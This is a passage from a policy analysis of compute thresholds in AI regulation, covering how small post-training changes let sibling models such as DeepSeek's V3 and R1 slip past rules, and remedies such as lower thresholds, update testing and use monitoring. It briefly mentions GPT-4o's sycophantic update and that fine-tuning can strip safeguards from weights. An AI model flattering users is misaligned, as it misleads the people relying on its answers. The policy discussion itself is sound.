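The first figure is about as much compute as V3's entire pretraining used. The second is within the range of estimates for R1-Zero's training, about 5 × 10^21 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A company could therefore become a provider by applying R1-Zero's training to a model whose compute is unknown, but not by applying it to V3, whose compute is public. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute can lower the threshold for everyone who builds on its model.

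Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out two more gaps. The guidelines don't specify whether a company's successive modifications are counted together, so it is unclear whether four rounds at 10% each would meet the criterion. Nor do they specify who is responsible for a modification below a third. Orrick thinks the duty implicitly stays with the original provider unless the customer markets the result under its own name. The original provider may not know what its customer changed. It can demand this information by contract, but an open model could lose its exemptions under such terms, because its licence has to let anyone modify it freely.

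### Lowering the threshold or counting more

A lower threshold for models with reasoning training is the simplest remedy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models and applying a smaller figure, such as 10^24, to those trained to benefit from a lot of inference compute. Ord's reason is that more thinking at the time of use can make up for less training. As a rough rule,

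effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

If each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. This can't hold for every task, and Ord notes that many techniques plateau well before a 10,000-fold increase.

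The lower figure would cover R1, which used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ord concedes that this threshold would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut. V3, for example, is hard to classify because it had only conventional reinforcement learning, but its fine-tuning data included reasoning examples from an R1-series model. Because reasoning training is now so common, the lower threshold might also soon become the main one and cover many models that pose little risk.

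Counting later training more fully would close some loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses an American executive order, since revoked by President Trump, that set a threshold of 10^26 operations but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because they found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% when it used 14.4%. R1 improved far more from later training that used about 5% of the original compute. The fine-tuned models they plot, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, all predate reasoning training, which probably explains why the proposed cutoff is so high.

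California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set an even higher threshold. It would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about nine times V3's pretraining compute, and cost more than $10 million. Models with smaller changes would have been "derivatives" of the covered model, so the bill at least had a category for siblings that didn't assume a small modification changes nothing.

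Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest adjusting the total for techniques that save compute, by a factor of up to about 10 for distillation and similar reuse. But compute-equivalent gains vary too much between benchmarks for a fixed multiplier to be fair. A developer and a regulator could each choose a benchmark that supported their preferred total.

Including the teachers' training compute in a distilled model's total is easier to defend, at least when the same company trained the teachers. It would stop a developer from keeping reinforcement learning out of the count by running it on a teacher. Developers would have to keep more records, though, and may not know the figure for outside teachers. Even a perfect count would give V3 and R1 nearly the same total.

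### Testing each update and testing the base

Because small amounts of training can change a model so much, a regulator could require a fresh evaluation after every material update, which would directly address differences between models built on the same base. Deciding which updates are material is difficult, since the amount of added compute is a poor guide and the developer has an interest in calling changes minor. Full evaluations are also slow and expensive. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and an outside tester might need weeks for each one.

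A two-stage process would cost less. The developer could run a fixed set of tests on every snapshot and do a full evaluation when scores change by more than the normal variation between runs. But fixed tests can't detect changes in behavior they don't measure, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's sycophantic update. The developer should therefore also run some full evaluations on a schedule, whatever the fixed tests find.

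Another option is for the developer to estimate the worst case before release by post-training the base to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and testing the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, fine-tuning one of them to maximize its capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. Defenders of thresholds want compute to indicate what others could make from the base, and this kind of test comes closest to measuring that.

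The test is most useful for open models, because a developer can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. For a closed model, the developer controls later training and can test each version before release. The test takes considerable resources, including specialists, suitable training tasks and secure handling of the resulting model. It also gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since someone may later find better data or a better method. A developer could get a reassuring result by training the model badly, so a regulator would need to see how much effort went into the training.

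### Triggers based on capability, company or use

A rule could depend on capability instead of compute. The AI Act partly does this already, since compute only creates a presumption about capability and the Commission can add benchmarks to the criteria. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

Capability is the right thing to regulate but hard to measure consistently. CAISI and DeepSeek-AI got scores of 25.4% and 49.2% for R1 on the same software benchmark, so R1 would have fallen below or above a legal line at 40% depending on whose score was used. A developer could also stay below the line by testing with a poor prompt or a short token limit. Someone also has to test a model to know whether the rule applies to it, which would burden small developers if there were no cheaper filter first. Capability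 tests therefore seem better as a second stage after a compute threshold, and as a way to catch exceptional models below it, than as a replacement for it.

Rules can also apply to companies. California and New York impose their fullest duties only on developers that have both more than $500 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold. A rule based on the company alone would cover every model it builds on the same base, including unreleased ones, and no one would have to decide which updates count as new models. But it would miss small companies that post-train an open base model. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require more legislation.

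Caputo recommends more transparency, more expertise within government, and monitoring of other inputs, such as data, inference compute and new algorithms. For siblings, the most useful disclosure would cover which base each model uses, where it branched off, what later training it had and how much inference compute its published scores required. This would take little effort, although developers may regard some of it as a trade secret. It would let regulators focus their limited testing time on the updates most likely to matter.

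The remaining option is to regulate models in use. The EU's compute threshold does not count inference compute, so two models built on the same base can have the same legal status even if one writes ten times as much before answering. Ord warns that adding inference to the threshold would make a model's status depend on how each customer uses it. It seems more practical to put separate duties on the companies that run models, such as checking the identity of heavy users and watching for dangerous requests.

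Ansari assessed twenty such measures for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, but that doesn't mean they are ready to support a law. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the weights. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run. These measures work best for closed models on a company's own servers and are much less effective when people run open weights on their own machines. Anyone with open weights can also create a new sibling without telling a regulator.
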